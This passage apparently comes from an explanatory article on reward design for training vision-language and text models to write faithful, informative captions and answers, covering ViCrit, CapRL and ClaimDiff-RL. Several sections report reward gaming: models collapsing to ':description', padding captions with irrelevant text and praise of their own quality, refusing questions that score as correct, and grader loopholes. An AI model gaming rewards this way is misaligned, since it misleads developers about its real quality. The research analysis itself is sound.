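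Narrower training similarly lowered the model's scores. When Sarch and colleagues trained the model on only one of the other five categories, its score on open-ended tasks fell by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Training on captions and instructions alone lowered the scores in every other category by 2.1 to 7.7 points, so the model needs training on a mix of categories.

The released 7-billion-parameter model gained most on MMIFEval (13.0 points), a benchmark that tests whether responses follow explicit instructions. The model has therefore recovered in the sense that it writes full responses again, but these may still contain false statements, which the text-only grader could not check.

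### Faithfulness and coverage

A description is faithful if its statements are true, and it has good coverage if it includes the details that matter. The photograph of the bus stop contains no dog. Suppose five details in it matter: the woman, the bus stop, her blue umbrella, a bench and a timetable.

| Caption | Details that are true | Important details included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A woman. | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
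| A woman waits at a bus stop under a blue umbrella, beside a bench and a dog. | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

If the reward is the share of details that are true, the short first caption earns 1 and the longer second one only 0.8, although the second is much more useful. GRPO magnifies the difference. In a group with four captions of each kind, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, as if the long ones were wrong. CHAIR has the same weakness. A reward for coverage alone has the opposite problem, because the model can list everything that people usually see at bus stops without losing any reward for the dog that isn't there.

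Suppose each true detail adds 1 to the reward and each false one subtracts $c$. Mentioning a detail that is true with probability $p$ raises the expected reward if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$, the same threshold as for answering instead of abstaining. If true details add nothing, mentioning a detail never raises the expected reward, however confident the model is. A good reward therefore has to give credit for coverage, which requires some record of what matters in the image.

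### Long answers get shorter

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in two text-only models. During training, GPT-OSS-120B split each long answer into individual claims and checked them against reference documents. The answer received a reward of 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise.

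This all-or-nothing rule strongly favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried to offset this with a penalty for low information density of 0.2 for an answer that said just enough, 0.1 for one with some extra information and 0 for a rich one. In this example, the penalty is too small, because the short answer's reward would still average 0.57 and the long one's 0.36.

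Qwen3-4B became much more accurate, but its answers contained fewer claims:

| Test | Answers without a false claim | Claims that are true | Claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 |
| FActScore | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |

On LongFact, these figures imply that the average answer went from 20.3 true and 2.3 false claims to 14.3 true and 0.4 false ones, so it lost about two false claims but also six true ones. On FActScore, part of the change comes from refusals, because the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the questions and the scoring counts an answer without claims as correct.

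Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative:

- They gave a bonus if a language model judged the new answer more informative than the untrained model's answer. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the untrained model's answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones.
- They rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. This produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

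The second result is unsurprising, because a reward that counts claims increases as much for a false claim as for a true one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, once an answer contains one false claim, adding more doesn't lower its reward.

### ViCrit: finding a planted error

One way to avoid grading descriptions is to have the model check them instead of writing them. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with detailed captions, averaging 196 words, that people had written for the PixMo-Cap dataset. GPT-4 replaced one short phrase in each caption with a false but plausible one. In one example from GPT-4's instructions, a phone's low battery level of 15–20% becomes a high level of 75–80%. The vision-language model receives the image and the altered caption, and has to quote the false phrase.

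A program can then grade the answer by matching text. A correct phrase earns a reward of 0.9, and the right format adds 0.1. Lucky guesses are much rarer than with four options because a long caption contains dozens of phrases. The team made 875,000 altered captions from 384,000 images and used them to train the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

The grading has two weak points. The grader accepts extra words around the false phrase if the model copies them exactly, and the published rule doesn't limit how many. Read literally, it would reward a model for copying the whole caption. The human captions also contain some mistakes, and a model that correctly points one out gets no reward, because the grader checks only for the planted error.

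The trained models improved on some kinds of error and got worse on others. ViCrit-Bench, a set of 607 altered captions that people had checked, gives these shares of errors found:

| Planted error | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 23.8% | 46.3% | 36.3% | 48.8% |
| Count | 12.5% | 38.8% | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Position | 9.9% | 6.2% | 28.4% | 17.3% |
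| Text in the image | 45.6% | 21.5% | 54.4% | 25.3% |
| All eight types | 21.9% | 35.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses on position and text to an imbalance in the training data. This explanation is surprising for text, because they had instructed GPT-4 to alter text in the image more often where possible.

### From spotting errors to writing captions

ViCrit never rewards the model for writing a caption, but the captions improved anyway. Wang and colleagues computed CHAIR on 500 COCO images. They also trained the same models to imitate about 900,000 ordinary PixMo-Cap captions, without any planted errors:

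| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | Average of eight general benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, untrained | 28.0% | 5.1% | 50.6 |
| 7B, imitating captions | 25.5% | 4.4% | 48.4 |
| 7B, ViCrit | 25.2% | 4.5% | 53.0 |
| 72B, untrained | 26.4% | 4.8% | 59.8 |
| 72B, imitating captions | 21.6% | 3.6% | 60.8 |
| 72B, ViCrit | 21.0% | 3.9% | 63.2 |

Some of the benefit seems to carry over to writing, but it is modest. The improvement is 14 captions out of 500 for the smaller model, which could be chance, and 27 for the larger one.

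It is also doubtful that better error-spotting caused the improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 points at finding planted errors and the 72-billion-parameter model gained only 0.6, yet the larger model's captions improved more. Imitating ordinary captions reduced invented objects about as much as ViCrit did. ViCrit's advantage is clearer in general accuracy, where it raised the smaller model's average by 2.4 points while imitation lowered it by 2.2. The comparison also leaves out caption length and coverage, so the trained models may have invented fewer objects partly because they mentioned fewer.

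### CapRL: questions that the caption must answer

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, reward the caption itself. A good caption, in their view, lets a reader who can't see the image answer questions about it. Vision-SR1 applies a similar test to a description written for one question, but in CapRL the model doesn't know the questions when it writes the caption. The reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model, and the reward is its accuracy:

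$$R(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $N$ is the number of times the program draws a question about the image, and $r_k$ is 1 if the reader chooses the right option and 0 if not. The program shuffles the options each time. If the caption is "A woman waits under a blue umbrella", the reader can answer a question about the umbrella's colour but has to guess what stands beside the woman.

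Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote five multiple-choice questions for each chart, document or photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then answered each question four times with the image and four times without it. Xing and colleagues kept the questions that the 3B model usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Training on rejected questions instead lowered scores by 1.1 points, because the model reading the caption could answer many of them whatever the caption contained.

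Qwen2.5-VL-3B filtered the questions and was also the model trained to write captions. The remaining questions therefore mostly concern details it could already identify when asked, and the training mainly teaches it to include those details in its captions. This may be why the training needs so little data. In a test with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions per image raised it to 48.5.

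For the main comparison, a text-only model answered questions from 11 benchmarks using only the captions:

| Captions from | Average | InfoVQA (infographics) | MMStar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| The same, with CapRL | 48.3 | 64.8 | 55.0 |
| The same, with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 | 33.6 | 45.4 |
| The same, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
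| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 | 60.8 | 55.0 |

After CapRL training, the small model matched one 24 times its size, although this test closely resembles the reward. A more independent test used the captions to train new models. With the same images, a model trained on CapRL's captions averaged 59.9 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for one trained on the existing DenseFusion captions.

The two judges in the table gave each caption an overall score, and both were biased by its length. UnifiedReward favoured short captions, and the model ended up writing only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured long ones, so the model padded its captions with irrelevant text and praise of their quality. Xing and colleagues conclude that such judges are fundamentally unreliable, but both judges have only about 3 billion parameters, so the evidence supports this only for small judges.

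CapRL's reward does little to keep descriptions faithful to the image, however. An invented dog lowers the reward only if it leads the reader to a wrong answer. If the description leaves out the umbrella's colour, the reader still guesses the right one of four options about 25% of the time. Naming a colour therefore raises the expected reward whenever the model is more than about 25% confident in it.

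The results fit this incentive. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, an extension to video, scored image captions separately for factuality and coverage:

| Model | Factuality | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, after training | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 83.8 | 69.7 |

Coverage rose by 14.4 points and factuality by only 1.2. If factuality is roughly the share of true statements, a caption that grows from 20 statements to 30 would contain about six false statements instead of four. This type of training makes descriptions more informative, but it may not reduce the number of hallucinations a user reads.

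Yang and colleagues also added a reward that limits caption length, to stop the model from writing down everything a question might cover. The reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Because the limit is so high, it prevents extreme padding but doesn't affect ordinary captions.

### ClaimDiff-RL: counting errors and omissions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) grades faithfulness and coverage together but counts the two kinds of error separately. Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model, receives the image, a reference caption and the caption from the model being trained. It lists the differences between the captions and checks each one against the image. For each difference, it can find either caption wrong, or both, or neither. It records the type of each error, such as a wrong colour or an omitted detail, and its severity.

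Suppose the reference caption is "A woman waits at a bus stop under a blue umbrella. A dog sits by a bench." The model writes, "A woman waits at a bus stop under a black umbrella, next to a timetable." With a weight of 1.6 for false statements and 1 for omissions, the judge would find:

| Difference | Model's error | Reference's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella's colour | 1.6 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.6 |
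| Bench | 1 | 0 |
| Timetable | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The program turns these totals into one of two rewards:

$$R_{\text{relative}}=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{E_M-E_R}{w\,D}\qquad R_{\text{actor}}=1-\frac{E_M}{w\,D}$$

$E_M$ and $E_R$ are the weighted errors of the model and the reference, $D$ is the number of differences, and $w$ is the largest weight, here 1.6. The relative reward is 0.50 because the two captions are equally flawed. The actor-only reward, which leaves out the reference's errors, is 0.59.

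Under these rules, omitting details lowers the reward in this example. If the model writes only "A woman waits at a bus stop", it makes no false statement, but because it omits the umbrella and the bench, the relative reward falls to 0.46 and the actor-only reward to 0.58. Adding a true detail that the reference lacks raises both rewards, to 0.56 and 0.68. A model could therefore dilute its errors with trivial true details. The judge's instructions treat repetition and needless hedging as errors, and a further penalty applies to captions with many phrases like "might be".

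The experiments started with Qwen3-VL-32B, fine-tuned on captions that Gemini had written. GRPO training then used 10,000 images with eight captions each, so one pass required 80,000 judgements from Gemini. For comparison, the same judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with or without the reference caption.

The single scores quickly reduced hallucination, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. The two ClaimDiff-RL rewards kept captions longer. Scores on a benchmark called Capability, which measures both correctness and thoroughness, show the cost of leaving things out:

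| Training | Average F1 | Counting objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Single score, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 |

A strong judge therefore doesn't prevent the shortening of captions that Xing and colleagues saw with UnifiedReward. Whether captions get shorter or longer depends on the judge, though, since training with their other judge made them longer.

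Separate counts also let a developer choose how cautious the model should be. These are the average numbers of errors per caption on 160 images with human-written captions, after training with the relative reward and different weights for minor, medium and severe errors:

| Weights | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

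Per caption, the model makes 0.86 fewer false claims in the last row than in the first, but it omits 0.43 more facts. Changing the weights still trades false claims for omissions.

Gemini wrote the reference captions, gave the rewards and counted the errors in this test, so the results could partly reflect Gemini's systematic errors. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. When GPT-5.2 repeated the evaluation, its counts per caption correlated only moderately with Gemini's, at 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts, which suggests that omissions are harder to judge than false statements.

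The judge also depends heavily on having a second caption. In the same captions from the model trained with the relative reward, Gemini found 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had the human-written caption, but 0.97 and 0.44 when it had only the image. Even a strong vision-language model misses many errors if nothing points them out. In ClaimDiff-RL, a detail that both captions get wrong in the same way never appears on the list of differences.
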